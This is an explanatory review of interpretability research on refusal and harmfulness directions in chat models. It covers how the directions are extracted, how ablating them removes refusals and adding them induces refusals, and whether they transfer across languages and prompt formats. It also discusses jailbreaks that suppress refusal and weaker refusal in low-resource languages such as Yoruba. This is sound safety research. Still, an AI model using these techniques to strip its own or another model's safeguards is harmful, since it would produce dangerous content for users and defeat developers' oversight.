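# Do refusal and harmfulness directions transfer across languages, harm categories and chat templates?

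## What is a refusal direction, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's activations that governs whether the model declines a request. Researchers compute it by comparing the activations from harmful and harmless requests. If they remove the activations' component along that direction, the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse, and if they add the direction, it refuses requests it would otherwise answer. Most published directions come from English prompts in one fixed format, with the harmful prompts drawn from a few public collections. A direction transfers if it keeps its effect in another language, such as Thai or Tajik, on a kind of harm those collections leave out, or in a different prompt format.

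### Where refusal sits in a chat model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The models in this literature are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer updates. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token. Each layer then adds two outputs to the vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

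Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it remains for all later layers unless one of them adds its opposite. The idea of a refusal direction also relies on the hypothesis that a concept such as sentiment or topic corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

After its initial training, a transformer only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on dialogues, and much of its tendency to refuse comes from preference tuning. Annotators (people or another model) compare two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the better answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the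 chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. When annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as the typical source of refusal, alongside other training methods. None of these methods specifies a direction inside the model, so the existence of one is an empirical finding.

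Chat software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of fixed special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. The tokens after the user's request matter most here. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can use the whole request when it processes these closing tokens. They are also the same for every prompt, so differences in their activations between prompts reflect the request.

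### Computing, removing and adding a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the recipe that most later work reuses. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts, take the activation at one layer and one closing token of the template, and average over the prompts; call the result μ. Do the same with harmless prompts and call that average ν. The difference in means is

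r = μ − ν

Both its direction and its length carry information. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the direction alone, and the projection x · r̂ is a single number that measures how far an activation x lies along it. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Addition shifts the activation by a multiple α of the difference:

x′ = x + α r

Arditi and colleagues added r without rescaling it (α = 1). This moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, since ν + r = μ.

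They ablated the direction at every layer and every token, but added it at only one layer, again at every token. If a researcher removes the component only at layer 12, layer 13 can write it back using other traces of the request in the residual stream. Removing it after every contribution to the stream prevents this. A component added at layer 12 is carried to all later layers, so adding it again at each one would make the total shift many times larger than the gap that r measures. The length of r is also specific to its layer, because it is the distance between two averages at that layer.

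Ablating a direction at every layer is a precaution that isn't always necessary. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) removed a closely related direction at one layer at a time. At the best middle layer, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost no harmful prompts, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each refused fewer than 15% of them. Refusal rates stayed much higher when the ablation was outside the middle layers. This would be expected if later layers rebuild what an early ablation removes, and if the model has already used the direction by the time a late ablation removes it.

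Each combination of layer and closing token yields a candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate on a small validation set and kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the model towards refusing harmless prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and the layer had to be in the first four fifths of the network, so that the vector did not merely block particular words such as "sorry". The chosen vector has therefore already passed tests of ablation and addition in English under the model's own template. Its success under those conditions is partly a result of selection, and it does not have that advantage in a test of transfer.

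### The result that started the literature

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Developers had used preference tuning to train some of the models to refuse, and fine-tuning on examples to train the others. The harmful training set had 128 instructions from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless set had 128 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose among candidate directions.

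The ablation test used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that spans ten categories, from harassment and fraud to malware. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

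Arditi and colleagues concluded from these two results that a single direction is both necessary for refusal (models stop refusing without it) and sufficient (adding it makes them refuse). Sufficiency holds more firmly for some models than for others. On the validation prompts, adding the chosen vector gave Gemma 7B average log-odds of 6.9 for opening its response with a refusal, which is close to certainty, while Llama-3 70B's average was 0.13, which is close to even odds.

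A later retest supports the single-direction claim but suggests that the direction is not unique. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions an intervention needs before adding more stops helping. For refusals produced by safety training, one direction was enough for both ablation and addition in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. But three ways of extracting a direction from the same prompts gave distinct vectors that controlled refusal about equally well. It is therefore safer to say "a refusal direction" than "the refusal direction", whether or not different harms have different directions.

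It is also unclear what such a vector represents. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and concede that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal. They also found that in base models, which have had no safety training and do not refuse, activations are already similar to the direction on harmful prompts and much less so on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to reuse a distinction that the model already had. The choice of prompts adds to the ambiguity. In their 2025 multilingual study, Wang and colleagues first discard harmful prompts that the model would not refuse, so every harmful prompt in their contrast is also a refused one. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model represents harmfulness and refusal differently.

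### A worked example in two dimensions

In this made-up example, activations have two coordinates instead of thousands, and the model refuses whenever their projection onto r̂ exceeds 5.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection onto r̂ | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 | refuses |
| English, harmful | (3, 5) | 5.8 | refuses |
| English, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 | answers |
| English, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 | answers |
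| Second language, harmful | (3, 2) | 3.4 | answers |
| Second language, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 | answers |

The English harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the English harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 onto r̂. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero, so the model now answers. Zero is lower than the projection of either English harmless prompt. Ablation has moved the activation to a point that no prompt in the table occupies, rather than turning the harmful prompt into an ordinary harmless one.

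In the second language, the harmful prompt projects to 3.4 and the harmless one to 0.6. Every English harmless prompt also projects well below 3.4, so a cut-off at 3 would sort all six prompts correctly. The model still answers the harmful prompt because 3.4 is below the refusal threshold of 5. A direction computed from these two prompts alone would be (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the English one. Ablating the English direction has no visible effect, since the model already answers both prompts. Adding the full English vector raises the harmful prompt's projection to 8.4 and the harmless prompt's to 5.6, so the model refuses both. Adding 0.4 of the vector raises them to only 5.4 and 2.6, so the model refuses just the harmful prompt.

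Aziz and colleagues report this pattern in all three real models they tested. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower average projections than those in high-resource languages, while harmful and harmless prompts remained separable in most languages. The example's sharp threshold is its most artificial part. The models still did not refuse some prompts even after the researchers added the direction, so a real model's refusal depends on more than one number.

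### Four meanings of "transfer"

Studies use "transfer" for four different findings: the direction still sorts prompts, two conditions yield similar directions, ablating the direction lowers refusal, or adding it raises refusal. In the example, the English direction meets the first two criteria, but ablating it does not lower refusal, and adding it raises refusal only at the right dose.

Sorting is the easiest to measure. Researchers project the new prompts onto the old direction and compute the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change when every score in a language drops by the same amount, even though such a drop can stop the model from refusing.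 A high AUC also does not show whether the model uses the information. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a classifier that predicts truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that the classifier shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

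Activations can also influence a model's answer when a linear classifier can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for middle-layer activations in image models that count objects. The final-layer activations gave the count accurately but had no influence on the answer. A poor AUC therefore doesn't prove that a refusal direction has stopped working, though a direction that can't sort prompts is unlikely to have much effect.

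The similarity between two directions is their cosine, the product r̂₁ · r̂₂ of their unit vectors, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Computing it requires no generated text, but the cosine alone isn't enough to tell whether two directions have the same effect on behaviour. A model can completely fail to refuse despite a high cosine, as in the example, and directions with a low cosine can produce the same behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors for the same layer by three methods, with cosines between them of only 0.10 to 0.42. The vectors still acted through largely the same parts of the network, with about 90% overlap, and the circuit they traced for one vector also carried the effect of another. Even a cosine of 0.10 is unlikely to be an accident, because two random directions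 in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Estimation error also lowers cosines. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studied a behaviour other than refusal, computed the difference in means separately on two halves of the data and got a cosine of 0.82 between the results. Directions from ridge regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, sorted the test items about equally well, but their cosine was only 0.29. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a trained classifier is fitted to separate all the points as well as possible. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) likewise found that trained classifiers and contrast vectors pointed in different directions despite nearly identical accuracy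 (51.2% and 51.5% on a three-way task). A cosine of 0.7 between English and Korean directions would therefore mean little without the cosine between two separate estimates of the English direction.

Cosine similarity still gives a reasonable first guess about behaviour, but researchers have to test the behaviour directly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) looked at vectors that researchers add for purposes unrelated to safety. In most models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted how much it changed the success rate of attacks.

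Ablation tests whether refusal under the new condition depends on the old direction. The test is informative only if the model refuses enough harmful prompts before ablation. If the model already complies with 90% of harmful prompts in some language, even a perfect ablation can raise compliance by at most ten percentage points, and a null result is almost no evidence that the direction fails to transfer. Addition is similarly uninformative when the model already refuses nearly everything.

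Adding a direction and ablating it can give mismatched results even when both have room to change the model's behaviour. A model may have a second route to refusal, so that adding the direction triggers refusal but ablating it leaves the other route intact. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found a mild version of this. Adding its direction produced the behaviour, but 9 of 50 completions in one split and 5 of 50 in the other still showed it after ablation. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found the opposite mismatch. Ablating an English direction in Qwen2.5-14B removed most of the few refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir and Tajik, but adding it cut compliance with harmful prompts only to 41% and 43%, compared with 1% in Belarusian. The fixed amount added may be too small for prompts that start from a low projection, or the later layers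 may need something besides this component. Testing a single value of α cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Adding a direction may also fail to change a model's behavior because the dose is too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout identified perfectly whether a statement was true, yet adding that direction left the model's rate of truthful answers at zero. The largest dose in that test was small, at 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. Stronger doses are a fairer test of whether a direction can affect behavior, but they cause more side effects, which need controls.

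### Which controls a transfer claim needs

Any large enough push to a model's activations can disturb it, so researchers need to compare a direction's effect with that of a random direction of equal length (for ablation, a random unit vector). *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a good result for this control. Ablating a random direction at every layer changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one split and 44 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. The control is usually stricter for addition than for ablation, because an activation with thousands of coordinates usually has only a tiny component along a random direction, and removing it changes little. Researchers also need this control when they use a direction for sorting and tune the cut-off on a few examples. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a random direction on the same examples as their classifier, and the classifier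 beat it in all three models.

Tests need harmless prompts too, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. Without the harmless row, the full-strength addition in the worked example would count as a success. The usual summary is refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. For ablation, harmless prompts show whether the model still behaves normally. Arditi and colleagues ran their modified models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found most scores within the margin of error, with exceptions in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every model.

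A measure of compliance can also mistake gibberish for compliance. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation sets a component to zero without any guarantee that zero is a meaningful value, and describes a model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, that produced nonsense under ablation. Nonsense contains no refusal, so a simple count of refusals would record the ablation as successful. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 retest of refusal's dimensionality, count an intervention as successful only if the response is also coherent.

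Multilingual evaluations can also mistake failed answers for refusals, even without any intervention on the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) classified the responses that a judge had labelled non-harmful, for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In English, 70.1% of them were real refusals. In six other languages the share ranged from 23.3% to 60.8%, and much of the rest were failures to produce a usable answer. So if adding a direction produces more "safe" responses in a language the model handles poorly, the increase could come from failed answers instead of refusals.

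All of these measurements depend on how the responses are labelled. Arditi and colleagues used both a search for stock phrases and a safety classifier, because each misses cases. A response can open with an apology and then comply, or it can contain neither an apology nor anything harmful. English phrase lists don't work for Yoruba, so multilingual studies use a model as judge, sometimes after machine translation into English, which adds errors. Aziz and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 600 responses. It agreed with the human labels 92.5% of the time (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.787), and it mislabelled non-refusals as refusals more often than the reverse. Such checks should report agreement separately for each language, because a judge that is less accurate in Khmer than in French would create a gap in the results even if the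 model treated both languages alike.

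## Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

A direction computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones may track harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by studying harmful prompts that models answered and harmless prompts that they refused, and by measuring activations at two tokens instead of one. They used the open chat models Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

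### Two tokens, four groups of prompts

One token is the last in the user's request. The other is the last closing token of the chat template, after which the model begins its answer. Both can attend to the whole request. Zhao and colleagues suspected that refusal forms over the closing tokens, because the models refused less often without them (Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 59%).

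They sorted prompts by harm and by the model's response, which gives four groups. Harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered supplied two cluster centres at each layer. For any other activation h, the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ refused harmful) − cos(h, μ answered harmless)

is positive when h is closer to the refused harmful prompts. These two groups differ in both harm and response, so they can't show which of the two drives the clustering. That takes harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room.

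At the last token of the request, the answered harmful prompts mostly fell near the refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless prompts fell near the answered harmless ones. At the last closing token, the prompts clustered instead by whether the model refused or answered. This clustering appeared from the early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only from later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens and found that both groups clustered by harm in all three models only at the last token of the request.

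The reversal is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the two halves of the comparison seem to use different answered prompts. Under the full template, the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which has 44 classes of request, to find harmful prompts that the models answer. When measuring at the last token of the request, they could also count prompts that a model answers only when the closing tokens are missing. Many of those would come from AdvBench, which also supplies the prompts used to compute the refused harmful centre, so they might well fall near that centre whatever the last token of the request encodes.

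A classifier built from the same score, which Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard, gives a more direct figure. It averages the end-of-request score over all layers and labels a prompt harmful if the average is positive. It correctly flagged 93.9% of the harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that Llama-2 answered, but only 59.3% of those that Llama-3 answered and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 answered. Some of the misses may be due to the cut-off at zero, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not be right.

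### What each direction does

From the cluster centres, Zhao and colleagues computed one direction at each token:

harmfulness direction = μ harmful − μ harmless, at the last token of the request

refusal direction = μ refused − μ answered, at the last closing token

In practice, the two directions differ mainly in which token's activations they are computed from. Their formulas suggest different contrasts, but for both directions the harmful prompts were mainly AdvBench and JailbreakBench prompts that the model refused, and the harmless prompts were ones it answered.

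Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts, at one layer and every input token. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer (9), and the refusal direction raised it to 100% (at layer 11). On Qwen2 and Llama-2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is not always sufficient to cause it.

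The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama-2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction was 0.57 for held-out refused prompts and −0.14 for answered prompts.

### The inversion question

Both vectors can make a model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't show whether they do the same thing. One might change how the model represents the request, with refusal as a consequence, while the other might only make refusing words more likely. Zhao and colleagues designed a prompt in which these two effects lead to opposite replies:

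1. Take a harmless request and put it in a sentence saying that a user wants to do this.
2. Append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Run the model without any intervention. It replies "No", which is the correct answer and also the kind of word that opens a refusal.
4. Add one of the two vectors and see whether the reply changes.

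When the request is harmless, the normal reply is "No". Adding a vector that makes the request register as harmful should change the reply to "Certainly", while adding one that only promotes refusal should leave it unchanged. When the request is harmful, the normal reply is "Certainly", so the researchers subtract the vector instead. The results on Qwen2 were as follows.

| Request | Normal reply | Intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
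|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | add | shifts towards "Certainly" | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | subtract | shifts towards "No" | mostly stays "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if the subtraction suppresses words of refusal regardless of the question. Other wordings and Llama-3 gave similar results, although Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the question to each model because small models sometimes answered the request instead. The effect can be far from complete. Subtracting a harmfulness direction averaged over many kinds of harm made Qwen2 reply "No" for only 52% of harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence.

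This is causal evidence because the text stays the same and only the activations change. Clusters could form even if the model never used the information that separates them. Intervening with each vector gives a different reply to the same question, so the two vectors can't be interchangeable.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the inversion question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing ones. Near the point where the reply begins, the refusal direction may make "No" so much more likely that it hides any change in how the model represents the request. The main comparison therefore can't establish that the refusal direction leaves that representation unchanged. In a like-for-like comparison in their appendix, they applied the refusal direction only to the request's own tokens, and it had almost no effect. At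 the same tokens, then, the harmfulness direction has an effect and the refusal direction has almost none, but the two don't have opposite effects.

### One construction, several names

The name of a direction is not a reliable guide to how researchers computed it. Arditi and colleagues subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones at a closing token, and called the result a refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method and name, with 450 prompts of each kind. Aziz and colleagues cite the same method but call their vector a harmfulness direction, even though they add and remove it to test whether refusal changes.

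Other papers changed the prompts or the token. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) contrasted harmless prompts with harmful ones that its model always refused, and called the result the "refusal direction". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, sorted requests only by the model's response. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, kept Zhao and colleagues' two tokens but used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens of the request.

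| Work | Groups contrasted | Token | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful, harmless | closing token | refusal |
| Aziz and colleagues | harmful, harmless | following Arditi and colleagues | harmfulness |
| Zhao and colleagues | mainly refused harmful, answered harmless | end of request | harmfulness |
| Zhao and colleagues | mainly refused harmful, answered harmless | last closing token | refusal |
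| Chua and colleagues | harmful, harmless | end of request | harmfulness |
| Chua and colleagues | harmful, harmless | closing token | refusal |
| Reblitz-Richardson | refused, answered | token where the template hands over to the answer | refusal |
| Llorente-Saguer | harmful, harmless | maximum over the request | harm |

If a model refuses every harmful prompt in the set and answers every harmless one, sorting the prompts by harm gives the same two groups as sorting them by response. The choice between the two methods matters only when the model makes errors, either on its own or because researchers induced them.

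Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful prompts, then compared the models' activations on those prompts and on harmless ones at the last closing token. Because the models answered both groups, the contrast did not separate refusals from answers. Adding the resulting vector to activations on harmless prompts still caused many refusals. Zhao and colleagues also cite a contrary finding by Siu and colleagues that, when a model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts, the contrast between the two groups at the same token may be poor at eliciting refusal. The closing token probably carries some information about harm as well as about the coming response.

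### Replications and objections

Chua and colleagues found the same pair of directions in five model families, but how separate the two are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers, until they are nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Zhao and colleagues got the most refusals from Llama-3 at layers 9 and 11, near that peak. So the best layers for steering may be those where the two directions are hardest to tell apart.

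Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. For the refusal direction, they compared a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt, which holds the request constant. At layer 27, this direction aligned with the refusal direction from the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to both harmfulness directions. This contrast is better controlled than sorting prompts, but they obtained the harmful answers by ablating the prompt's refusal direction, which may have caused some of the alignment. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) likewise reports that, in a multilingual model, a harm axis and the change in activations that accompanies refusal had cosines of at most 0.10.

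However, a low cosine between directions from different tokens is weak evidence that they represent two concepts. Llorente-Saguer compared a max-pooled harm direction with one from the last token of the template in four small chat models. The two were about 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29), yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such methods find a direction specific to the extraction procedure, rather than the single feature a model uses to detect harm. Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar dependence in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from further downstream, but 0.98 with one from the end of the request, where the two contrasts use overlapping prompts.

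The inversion test avoids this problem because it measures behaviour, but it has been only partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B and reversed the judgement in 33% of its replies. The first attempt on Llama-3.1-8B reversed 23%. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with a random direction of equal length as a control, the harm direction reversed none and pushed the replies slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues compared their harmfulness direction with the refusal direction and with directions from neighbouring tokens, but did not report a comparison with a random direction.

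Punctuation could also confound these results. Llorente-Saguer found that AdvBench prompts consistently end with a full stop, while Alpaca's harmless instructions usually don't, so punctuation alone separates the two collections almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues drew on both collections and took their harmfulness direction from the final token of the request, where a full stop would be, and they describe no step to remove it. The XSTest prompts they print end in question marks, so a direction that tracked full stops would also place them with the harmless prompts. Punctuation can't fully explain the separation, because Llorente-Saguer stripped it and still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.98. The clustering result is more exposed to this confound than the inversion result, because it is hard to see why a direction that tracked full stops would change a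 model's reply about whether a request could cause harm.

One result also conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' account of the closing token. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated Arditi and colleagues' extraction and found that, when projected onto the direction at layer 11, harmless prompts that the model had refused overlapped with the prompts it answered. Zhao and colleagues' account predicts that they should overlap with the refused prompts instead. A result from one layer doesn't settle the matter, especially as Llama-2 showed the predicted pattern only in later layers.

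### What the separation predicts

If recognition and refusal are separate, a model that fails to refuse a harmful request may have recognised the harm without this triggering a refusal, or it may have missed the harm even though its refusal mechanism is intact. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the first failure calls for repairing the link from recognition to refusal, that the second calls for more or better safety data, and that refusal rates can't distinguish between them.

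Models can stop refusing harmful prompts and still recognise them as harmful. Llorente-Saguer tested public versions of chat models from which others had removed the refusal direction. Harmful prompts remained as separable as in the original models, with AUCs within 0.003. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful prompts. The models began to answer new harmful prompts, but the harmfulness scores of those prompts hardly changed.

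Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, can make a model fail to recognise harm or fail to refuse despite recognising it. In Chua and colleagues' analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Jailbreaks that reword the request weakened the harmfulness direction while the refusal direction stayed active, and the model answered anyway. This second pattern counts against the claim that the refusal direction alone decides the response. The pattern may also vary between models that differ only in their random seed, since Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that pretraining with a new seed changes which jailbreaks succeed.

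Recognition and refusal can also weaken together. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) made harmful requests less explicit without changing their intent. Both the harmfulness and refusal readings fell as the model answered more of them. This fits Latent Guard's modest accuracy on answered prompts in Llama-3 and Qwen2, since the requests a model answers often have lower harmfulness readings.

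The two failures should respond differently to steering. If the model still recognises harmful prompts as harmful, adding a moderate amount of the refusal direction can raise refusal mainly on those prompts, as in the worked example. If it no longer recognises them, the same amount should raise refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts. But recognition does not guarantee that steering will be selective. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each input repeatedly through the same layers. With fewer passes, the models still held information about harm but refused less. Adding the refusal direction back raised refusal mainly on harmful prompts in one model, and by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts in the other two.

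## Does a direction taken from English work in other languages?

Most of the evidence so far comes from English prompts. Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Arditi and colleagues' method in 14 languages and found that ablating a refusal direction taken from English removes refusal in nearly all of them. In their title, they limit the claim that the direction is universal to safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses most harmful prompts.

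### The PolyRefuse prompts

The study's dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of English prompts and their Google translations into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. The English prompts come from the same collections Arditi and colleagues used. In each language, Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute directions, a small validation set to choose among those directions, and 572 harmful prompts for testing.

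Before drawing the harmful training prompts, they dropped those that the model was unlikely to refuse. They measured this with the log-odds that the response opens with a typical refusal token:

refusal score = log p(refusal token) − log(1 − p(refusal token))

A negative score means a refusal opening has a probability below one half, and the filter removes the prompt. The refusal tokens differ by language and model. In German they include "Ich". For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal token in Yoruba was "I", the same as in English, which suggests the model often refused Yoruba prompts in English.

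The filter removes more prompts in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B refuses nearly every harmful prompt in Spanish but only about one in six in Yoruba, so a Yoruba direction comes from an unusual minority of prompts.

Wang and colleagues translated the test responses back into English and used WildGuard, an open classifier, to label each one as a refusal or as compliance. A response can count as compliance without being harmful. For example, when asked in Korean for a body-shaming campaign, Gemma 2 9B after ablation wrote a campaign for a positive body image. Wang and colleagues say that such "shallow" jailbreaks are a fairly small fraction of the compliant responses, although the Japanese example they print is also shallow.

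They also checked the translations by translating the test prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. They give no scores for Chinese or Japanese. The errors could come from either translation, so it's unclear how many Yoruba prompts had lost their harmful meaning before they reached the model. If the model answered such a prompt, the answer would still count as compliance.

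### How often the models comply without intervention

These are the compliance rates of the unmodified models in seven of the 14 languages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
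| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is the only language in which the models answer more harmful prompts than they refuse. The label "safety-aligned" fits the others only loosely. Wang and colleagues highlight compliance rates above 10%, and on Qwen2.5-7B ten of the 14 languages exceed that rate. These include German, Chinese and Thai, which the study later uses as examples of safety-aligned languages.

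### Ablation and addition across languages

Wang and colleagues first ablated the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, even in models such as Gemma-2 9B that had refused almost everything.

In Yoruba, ablation raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%, which is about 70% of the possible increase. Gemma's Yoruba result is the most informative of the three in the table, because Llama-3.1-8B already complied with 83% of the prompts, leaving room for an increase of only 17 points.

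An English direction might work in every language because models rely on English internally. Wang and colleagues tested a stronger hypothesis, that a direction from any well-covered language works equally well. They computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the safety-aligned languages, and Gemma's compliance in Yoruba also rose above 90% with each direction. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well too.

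These results show that the directions are largely interchangeable, but they don't rule out that models rely on English. If a model converts a German request into a partly English representation before determining whether to refuse, German prompts would yield much the same direction as English ones.

Directions taken from Yoruba transferred poorly, though somewhat better on Gemma, which refuses Yoruba prompts more often than the other two models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a direction transfers only if the model is well aligned in the source language. The filter could also explain the poor transfer, because when few prompts produce refusals, the training set may be too unrepresentative to give a good estimate of the direction.

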